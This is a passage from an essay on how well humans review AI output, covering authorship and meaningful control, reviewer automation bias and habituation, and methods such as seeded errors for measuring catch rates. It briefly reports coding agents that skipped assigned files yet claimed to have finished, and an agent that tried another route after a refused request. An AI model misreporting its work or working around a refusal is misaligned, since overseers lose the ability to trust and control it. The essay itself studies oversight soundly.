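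The amount of changed text is therefore a misleading measure of review. A manager who used it to rank the charity's reviewers would put the stylist at or near the top and the checker at the bottom, tied with the reviewer who didn't read the text. A firm that keeps edit histories to support its copyright claims could easily make this mistake when a client asks whether anyone reviewed the work.

### Meaningful human control

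Some philosophers base both authorship and oversight on "meaningful human control," a phrase from the debate over weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should stay in control of lethal force but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

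Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. For example, the system has to detect any children at the target, and if their presence gives the commander a reason to call off the attack, it has to change course. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false.

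Right answers alone don't satisfy this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures it was trained on had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A reviewer who approves reports because their footnotes look tidy makes a similar mistake, and will be right only as long as the tidy reports happen to be accurate.

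Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for it. Nobody meets this condition if programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same thing could happen at the charity if the AI supplier knew that its system invented sources and the person who signed the report did not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is more than a way to find a culprit afterwards, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm.

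Their theory covers a whole system, so it isn't a direct test of one reviewer. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of lawmakers, and a system might be under control even if nobody approves its individual outputs. Being under control also doesn't make a system good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is to blame because the commander is in control of it.

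Yuxi Cao extends the theory to authorship in *What Makes Creation Human?* The original version of tracking works best when people have their reasons before the machine acts. A commander should, but an artist often discovers what she wants by seeing what she gets. Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions:

- The creator's reasons can form and change during the work.
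- The creator can evaluate those changes and accept or reject them, even if only by sensing that something is wrong.
- The changed reasons make an actual difference to how the work develops.
- The creator can reject the system's default direction and start one that it did not offer.

There must also be an identifiable person who understands what the AI did and can answer for the key choices.

In Cao's example, a user asks for a cat in boots and gets one, but the user's reasons may have shaped very little of the picture. Repeated prompting would not change this if the user only reacted to whatever appeared. A user's reason counts only if the work would have developed differently without it. This requirement is meant to exclude people who see a successful picture and then claim it is just what they intended.

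Cao also offers creators a list of questions adapted from those investors ask company founders. One is what kind of AI output the creator would reject even if it were visually impressive or technically fluent. This would be a good question for reviewers too, since someone who can't name anything they would refuse is probably approving output as a formality. A good answer is weaker evidence that the review is real because, as Cao warns, articulate people can explain decisions they never really controlled.

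Dynamic-reflexive tracking brings authorship closer to oversight because both depend partly on what would otherwise have happened. It also departs from US copyright law. Someone who set a picture's theme, structure and standards, and kept redirecting the machine that produced it, could meet all four conditions, but the Copyright Office would probably regard most of those choices as ideas. Cao says the framework is neither a legal test nor sufficient by itself for authorship.

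Even under Cao's conditions, the checker is not an author of the damp report, because the checker's reasons changed nothing in it. They would have changed the draft only if it had been faulty.

### Should one test cover both?

Medical journals come close to having a single rule. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must meet four criteria:

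1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

If the damp report were a journal article, probably none of its four reviewers would be an author. The stylist edited the language, which is not enough on its own. The checker reviewed the content and could approve it and answer for it, but did not help design the study and only arguably analysed its data. The same is true of the reviser, who also improved the prose. The most likely author is whoever framed the question and chose the evidence, if that person also reviewed the draft critically.

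An author who agrees to be accountable promises to ensure that any questions about the work are properly investigated, but this promise isn't evidence that the author has checked anything. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section added in the January 2026 edition, partly fills this gap by making humans responsible for reviewing AI-assisted content and ensuring that it is accurate.

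The case for applying one demanding test to every signature begins with the purpose of authorship. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* draws on Michel Foucault's observation that texts acquired real authors when someone could be punished for writing them, and describes authorship as a status that brings duties, such as not plagiarising, as well as rights. Under this view, anyone who wants the credit must also do the checking and answer for the result. Separate tests would let the stylist take credit for a polished report and disown its errors. A single test would also help readers, since few ask which claim a signature was meant to support.

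*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* argues that someone must be responsible when data turn out to be irreproducible or images may be fabricated, partly because a regulator might approve a medical product based on bad data.

These are good reasons to make authors check their work, but they don't show that checking makes someone an author. A historian whose book is full of wrong dates is still its author, which is why readers blame her for the errors. If copyright depended on accuracy, a rival publisher could reprint her inaccurate chapters without paying her.

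Journals can choose a stricter rule for their own purposes. *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* accepts that excluding AI systems from authorship because they lack moral responsibility may look like "sheer stipulation", but defends the stipulation. A rule that suits a medical journal may not suit a copyright office or a bank.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, doubts that even science follows the strict rule, because he thinks scientists can author a paper without being able to answer for it. He gives three options: drop responsibility as a criterion, keep it and substantially revise scientific practice, or require each author to answer only for their own intellectual contribution. The last option is attractive because it resembles a limited copyright claim. ICMJE already goes some way towards it by expecting authors to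 know which colleagues are responsible for the other parts. But this option can leave no one answerable for an error that arises between two contributions, for example when a statistician analyses the data correctly but misunderstands how a colleague collected them.

A single test could also make oversight worse. A checker's judgment is valuable partly because they did not write the report. Baum and Laux warn that someone who both runs and oversees a process is exposed to conflicts of interest and automation bias. If one person must do both, they suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to show where the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

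They also describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its models have reshaped her own sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override the system, but she is less able to assess it independently. In Cao's theory, a creator whose aims have changed through working with a machine can still be the author, as long as she reflected on the change and could have resisted it. So the closeness that authorship allows can be a handicap in a reviewer. If only authors could vouch for a work, the job would go to the people closest to it. A checker who had to contribute to qualify would also be tempted to make edits the report didn't need.

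ICMJE has a better solution for people like the checker, which is to list contributors who do not qualify as authors in the acknowledgements. These may specify what each person did, such as "critically reviewed the study proposal". The charity could state there that the checker had compared every claim with its source. ICMJE also advises journals to require written permission from everyone acknowledged, because readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement of the conclusions. The checker might reasonably agree to be credited for checking sources but refuse to endorse the report's recommendations.

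## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

A reviewer can have the time, the authority and the wish to find mistakes and still approve faulty work. Recent experiments, mostly with programmers and doctors, help explain why. The remedy depends on the cause, since training does little for a reviewer who has 96 seconds per case and extra time does little for one who wouldn't recognise the mistake.

### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

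Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to build small features with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect that the checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

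Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but much of what they did could not have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

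| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone and missed the defect | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example, and missed it | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

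The most common failure was running a check that could only confirm what the participant already believed, such as rerunning a working example. One participant instead noticed that the example never tested whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same. When the participant tested this, the code failed.

Other participants asked the agent to check its own work or to write the tests. This can help if the person understands what the tests cover, but an agent's account of its own checking is unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed it had completed the review or didn't mention the skipped files.

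The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in the hardest task, so 39% isn't a general estimate of how often programmers catch an agent's mistakes.

### Good faith and cosmetic sign-off leave the same record

Few of these failures seem to come from reviewers approving work without checking it. The same reviewers readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, and most of them looked for others. But a manager reading the log would see a completed task and a passing check, just as they would if nobody had reviewed the work.

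Reviewers were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one, so asking how sure they are doesn't reveal which happened. The time they spent is a better clue. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Participants spent about 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the silent defect, and about 43% when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues think participants may have been reading or reasoning during the pauses. Software that treats an idle keyboard as slacking would flag some of the best reviews and could easily mislead an employer.

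A reviewer who tries to find errors but misses them may need a better test or more knowledge of the subject. These would do little to help a reviewer who approves everything because rejecting an item is pointless or because four hundred more are waiting.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, affects even experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

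Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, partly because the researchers made up the suggestions.

Physicians reacted similarly to a chatbot's advice, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

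The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the drop in score on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

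This trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. An experiment with 223 healthcare professionals suggests they might have. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect AI recommendations reduced the professionals' accuracy to well below their unaided level. It also reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check, which is when an independent check would be most valuable.

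A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign of such deference. It compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who hadn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers regard as compelling evidence that the physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. This is reassuring about copying, but notes can also look alike because the chatbot reached the conclusions a physician would have reached anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

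### Fluent wording and convincing citations

A junior colleague's draft often gets vague or clumsy where the writer was unsure. An AI system can produce equally smooth prose whether or not the facts are right, so the reviewer loses that clue. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". The explanation is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent wording makes automation bias worse.

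The evidence about citations is better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians who worked in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported that answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

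The sources helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Among physicians who started with a wrong answer, 77% switched to the AI's correct one if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% if they didn't. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

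These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the convincing sources at random, so wrong answers with plausible support may have come up on harder questions, where physicians were less sure of themselves. Still, a fall from 92% to 35% is large enough to take seriously.

The result should concern the checker who compared every claim in the housing charity's damp report with its source. That method exposes an invented survey or a misquoted figure, but it is much less likely to catch a claim that matches a source which is out of date or describes a different kind of building. To catch that, the checker would also have to look for evidence against the claim.

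Comparing claims with sources also can't reveal what the AI left out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A physician could verify every line of such an answer and still not realize that the patient needed the test.

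### When errors are rare

If an AI system gets one output in 200 wrong and a reviewer checks 40 a day, she comes across an error about once a week. Her other checks find nothing, and each gives her a little more reason to skim the next. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday AI use said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Their coding experiment hints that this can happen quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one trouble-free task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

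Field data show reviewers gradually approving more AI-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers in public software projects over seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in each person's earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

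Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. That isn't obvious, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and well-founded trust is a good reason to spend less time reviewing. The agents received updates during those months and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code, so the figures fit both explanations.

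Experiments may also overstate how vigilant people are at work, because researchers need to include enough errors to measure how often people catch them. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, and few hospitals would keep a product that erred that often. But volunteers have less to lose than people at work, which may make them less careful. One participant in the coding study admitted checking less because the tasks felt unimportant.

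### Workload and requests for permission

Coding agents often ask the user for approval before running a command, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93% from the company.

Most commands are harmless, so even reviewers who read every one would approve most of them. To test whether reviewers were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

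Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change. In the new "auto mode", software decides whether most commands may run, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous ones. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, so 13.6% may be too low for a developer with years of work at risk. The decline within sessions is more informative because the stakes were equally low throughout.

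Some requests are also nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 31 of these, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had stopped reviewing requests altogether by turning on automatic approval, which some did to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

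Repeated approval is poor evidence that someone trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that approval can also come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

### Skill

In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, which suggests that some of them didn't know they were missing defects.

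An agent can give people work that they could not have produced themselves and so can't easily judge. The people who benefit most from its correct answers may also be the least able to catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. An employer who uses AI so that juniors can do senior work may be left with reviewers who can't tell when the AI is wrong.

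The evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI is weaker. One interviewee felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. That is believable, but showing it would require testing the same people's unaided work over months or years. The coding study shows only that less skilled people catch fewer errors, not why they are less skilled.

### Does review improve on the AI alone?

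Physicians who use AI often do better than physicians without it, but not always better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to an AI model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

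Chanda and colleagues published counts that imply a similar result. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), while the physicians' final answers were right in 608 (82.6%). Those final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 67 cases where the AI was right. A hospital that looked only at the 31 cases where physicians were right and the AI was wrong would think the review was working well.

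Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians each write treatment plans for six cases, two with conventional resources only, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. AI help improved the plans, but they still scored below those of leading AI models working alone. On average, the physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with GPT-5.4, and they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and GPT-5.4's own, so the physicians evidently knew things that the AI had missed.

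Human review sometimes adds little. In Anthropic's experiment, the software let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. Using the software and the testers together would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Medical Economics reports that an essay in the medical journal JAMA makes a similar point about tasks where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone. On those tasks, AI alone also tends to do better than the two together.

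The 36-person coding study gives the clearest evidence of people improving on an AI's output. The agent's code would have been wrong in all 71 silent-defect cases, and participants reduced the number of wrong cases to 43. But the researchers had planted those defects, so an employer can't conclude from this result whether review is worthwhile for an agent that is usually right.

### What helps

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's should help protect a reviewer's judgment, but may not protect it fully. The dermatology physicians all answered first, and when the AI was wrong, they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers they had started with. Because the study had no group that didn't answer first, nobody knows how many more they would have given up otherwise. A 2026 randomised trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both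 arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with the AI wasn't clearly better than the AI alone.

Even if answering before seeing the AI's output improves accuracy only slightly, it puts the reviewer's original view on file, so anyone can later see when the AI changed it. This suits a diagnosis or a loan decision better than a twenty-page report, which is too long to write twice. Before opening the draft, the charity's checker could still list the main points that a report on damp should cover, which would also help with omissions.

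Interfaces that show evidence have had mixed results. Citations helped the physicians on balance but made some wrong answers more persuasive, and *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten experienced programmers and researchers judged code changes from loose source fragments and from an organised list of the same evidence. They scored 18 out of 20 with the fragments and 20 out of 20 with the list, but both lost points came from one person who had misunderstood a label and had correctly said that the code needed repair. Participants felt that a tool based on this approach helped them understand an agent's changes faster.

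Showing reviewers what nobody has tested may work better than showing them more support for the answer. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding tools should explain what a passing check establishes and highlight the requirements it doesn't cover. They haven't tried this, but it fits their finding that many participants made checks that were too general.

Feedback looks promising too. After three tasks, the participants saw which of their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the gain, and at least one person had started to suspect a trap. Regular tests with known errors could give working reviewers the same kind of feedback.

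Fewer and better-chosen review points also make sense. The Claude Code users who approved 97% of permission requests rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plans come up far less often than permission requests, and users can judge whether a plan is what they want done. According to Digital Watch, experienced Claude Code users tend to stop approving each action but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. They may oversee the work more effectively with fewer approvals.

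Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. When software decides what a person sees, the person can't catch whatever the software wrongly lets through. Refusing an agent's request may also fail to enforce a limit. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent try another route and didn't know whether it still respected the limit.

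University tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats for three months found the work repetitive. Near the end of the term, Faas and colleagues made six changes to the tutors' interface. A filter let the tutors concentrate on conversations they had chosen, which made the task more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community with each other. The researchers studied the tutors' experience of the work and didn't establish whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. Less boredom should help a reviewer stay alert, but an organisation that installs such a filter would still have to check whether it does.

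## How to measure whether a review catches errors

A catch rate from an experiment with programmers or doctors is a poor guide to any other team's, because it depends on the errors, the people and the working conditions. An employer that wants to know how well its own reviewers catch errors has to measure them. It makes sense to check first whether they have enough time, which is the easiest test, and then look at the override rate. Seeded errors take more work, and second reviews and altered recommendations take the most.

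The employee who reviews 300 proposed account freezes a day is a convenient example, because her job produces plenty of numbers.

### Is there enough time?

A competent review takes at least the number of items multiplied by the minimum time per check. Comparing that total with the hours available shows whether the reviewer has time to check everything. If checking one freeze takes at least six minutes, checking 300 takes at least 30 hours. The employee has eight hours, so she can properly check at most 80 of them, however conscientious she is.

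The six minutes is the weak point in this sum, since a manager can pick whatever number makes the total fit. Timing competent reviewers on cases that contain known errors would give a better figure. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search for a hidden target. The chance of finding an error within t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/κ), where κ is the average time to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, the employee has a 27% chance of finding an error in the 96 seconds she has for each freeze. For a 90% chance, she would need about eleven and a half minutes per freeze, or more than 57 hours for a day's freezes.

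The formula assumes that she searches steadily, has no idea where the error is, and recognises it when she sees it. A good checklist should help her do better than the formula predicts.

Average workloads can also hide surges. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) considers an AI company whose staff review about 50 flagged records of AI agents' activity a week. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them would take nearly two years at their usual pace, although staff could probably work faster in an emergency.

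Reviewers and managers can both inflate recorded review time. A reviewer can leave a file open over lunch and log an hour of review, and a manager can count a reviewer's whole eight-hour day as review time when the reviewer also answers the phone.

### What the override rate can rule out

Many organisations already know their override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes in substance. It depends on three other numbers:

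o = e·s + (1 − e)·f

Here o is the override rate, e is the AI system's error rate, s is the reviewer's catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The first term of the sum is the share of outputs that are wrong and that the reviewer stops, and the second is the share that are correct but that she stops by mistake.

Suppose 8% of the proposed freezes are wrong and the employee overrides 1%. That is 24 wrong freezes and three overrides a day. Even if all three overrides are right, she catches only three of the 24 errors. We can therefore calculate from the two rates, without examining individual cases, that her catch rate can't exceed 12.5%.

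Now suppose 2% of the freezes are wrong and she overrides 2%. There are six wrong freezes and six overrides a day, but they may not be the same six. She may have caught every error with no false alarms, or caught none and overridden six correct freezes. A reviewer who rejected 2% of the freezes at random would have the same override rate.

An override rate well below the error rate is therefore strong evidence of a bad review, but a rate that matches the error rate is not evidence of a good one. This makes the override rate a poor target. If managers complain that 1% looks too low, the employee can raise it by rejecting a few harmless freezes each afternoon, without catching any errors. To detect token overrides, somebody has to check whether a sample of the overrides were right.

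Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This holds only over enough outputs. If the machine is wrong once in 200 times, there is a 61% chance that 100 outputs in a row contain no errors, and approving every one of them would be correct. An operator would have to approve about 600 outputs in a row before the chance of a run that long containing no errors fell below 5%.

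### Finding the error rate

The error rate has to be measured separately from the reviewer's overrides, because they don't include the errors she misses. The usual way is to take a random sample of outputs before review and have a competent person check them slowly, without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. If 16 out of 200 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. Even if the true error rate were only 5%, a reviewer who overrides 1% of outputs would catch at most 20% of the errors.

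The auditor will miss some errors too. This makes the error rate look lower than it is and the reviewer look better than she is, so a bad result is still valid.

According to Lijo, if an audit of k drafts finds no errors, the organisation can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k). After 100 drafts with no errors, the rate could still be about 3%. The organisation also needs a new estimate whenever the supplier updates the model.

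Errors found after a review also help measure how well it worked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample their AI-generated work and record the defects people discover in it, how serious they were, how long they took to find, and what kind of human review the work had received. These records give only a minimum count of defects, since some are never found.

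Auditing outputs before and after review gives a direct estimate of the catch rate. If 8% were wrong before the review and 6% are still wrong after it, the reviewer removed about a quarter of the errors. But this method needs large samples. With 200 outputs in each audit, those rates correspond to 16 errors and 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Seeded errors

Seeding the output with errors is a more efficient way to estimate the catch rate, because the tester knows where they are and can count how many the reviewer finds.

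If the employee's true catch rate were 20%, her chance of missing all 14 seeded errors would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Missing all 14 therefore rules out a catch rate of 20% or more with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, catching all 14 supports a catch rate of at least about 80%.

Results in the middle are much less informative. If she catches nine of the 14 errors, the 95% range for her catch rate is roughly 39% to 84% (using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions), so she might miss most errors or catch five out of six. Catching 36 out of 56, the same proportion, would narrow the range to 51% to 76%. To support a claim that her catch rate is at least 90%, she would need to catch 29 errors in a row.

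These figures assume that the seeded errors are about equally hard to catch and that each one is an independent test. If a reviewer misses fourteen errors because they never opened the report containing them, those misses amount to a single observation.

The test also needs outputs that are known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts who checked the system's ratings disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If only 5% of outputs were wrong, reviewers with those rates would object to nearly 12% of outputs, and about four in five of their objections would be mistaken, so their colleagues might soon start ignoring them.

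The same experts often noticed an error without acting on it. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. A tester should therefore count a seeded error as caught only if the reviewer corrects or stops the output, not if she merely doubts it.

### What airports learned about seeding

Airport security has used seeded errors for many years. Software called threat image projection merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener flags it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before returning to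 work.

Their study also shows that seeds can look fake. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and estimated that 34% of the airport's images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. A screener who learned to look for these flaws could get a high score and still miss a real bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, because screeners saw two-thirds of the images as realistic.

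Text has similar giveaways. A seeded sentence in the housing charity's damp report might use a different style of dash from the sentences around it, or make a claim so obviously false that a reviewer could reject it without checking.

The best errors to plant are ones the AI system has made, in roughly the proportions it makes them. They should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were places where Litvak had deleted information.

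Seeded errors that don't come from the machine can overstate how well a reviewer catches the machine's errors if she shares its blind spots. To measure this, Ghanem divides her miss rate on the machine's own errors by her miss rate on the independent seeds. A ratio of 1 means that her failures are independent of the machine's, and a higher ratio means that the two tend to fail together. If she misses 50% of the machine's errors and 20% of the seeds, the ratio is 2.5. Seeds taken from the machine's real mistakes reduce this problem, but they will probably be a little too easy to catch, because they include only mistakes that somebody managed to find.

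Seeded errors can do harm if they reach real use. The simplest precaution is to put them in copies. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this to test an AI system for checking research papers, putting six mistakes in each of 15 copies. A lender can use invented customers, so that a missed error doesn't freeze a real person's account. Someone other than the reviewer should keep the list of seeded errors and confirm that all of them have been removed before release. If outputs take effect immediately, live seeding is too risky, and the test has to use closed cases.

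The originals may also contain real mistakes that the tester doesn't know about. If the reviewer objects to something unexpected, someone should investigate before recording a false alarm.

Reviewers should know that seeding happens but not when. The seeds need to stay secret and change regularly, or reviewers will recognise them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests plausibly overstate everyday performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Seeding can also improve the performance it measures. Screeners find fewer threats when threats are rare, and the projected images make threats appear more often. An organisation that stops seeding after measuring a good catch rate may lose some of that improvement.

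Test results are of little use if nobody collects them. GAO, the US government's audit agency, found that some American airports had not sent their projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited the Transportation Security Administration's use of the results to improve training. An earlier GAO report, *Aviation Security*, cautioned that covert test results shouldn't be the only measure of an individual screener's performance. The same caution applies to reviewers of AI output, because a reviewer might score poorly if the 14 planted errors they received happened to be hard to catch.

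AI companies have begun to plant flaws in agents' work to test the software that monitors it. Pistillo and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, no company had published a comparable test of the people who review what the software flags.

### Second reviews and altered recommendations

A second review can reveal errors that nobody thought to seed. Another competent person checks a sample of the same outputs without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. The errors this second reviewer finds then serve the same purpose as seeded errors. If the second reviewer finds ten and the first had caught six of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 60%.

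This estimate is probably too generous, because both people are likely to miss the same difficult errors. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Letting the second reviewer see that a colleague has already approved the output can also easily spoil the test, because she may approve it too, out of politeness or to save time.

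The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can be misleading, because two people who each approve 95% of outputs at random will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts assessed 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science without knowing which working arrangement had produced each one. Their average kappa was 0.67, so they disagreed fairly often even with a shared scoring guide.

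None of this shows whether the reviewer reached her own view or followed the machine. A nearly direct test for cosmetic sign-off is to change the recommendation and keep the evidence the same. Half of the reviewers see a customer's file with a recommendation to freeze the account, and the other half see the same file with a recommendation to leave it open. If 95% of the first group and 10% of the second freeze the account, the recommendation has moved the decision by 85 percentage points. A difference of 100 points would mean that the reviewers are adding nothing.

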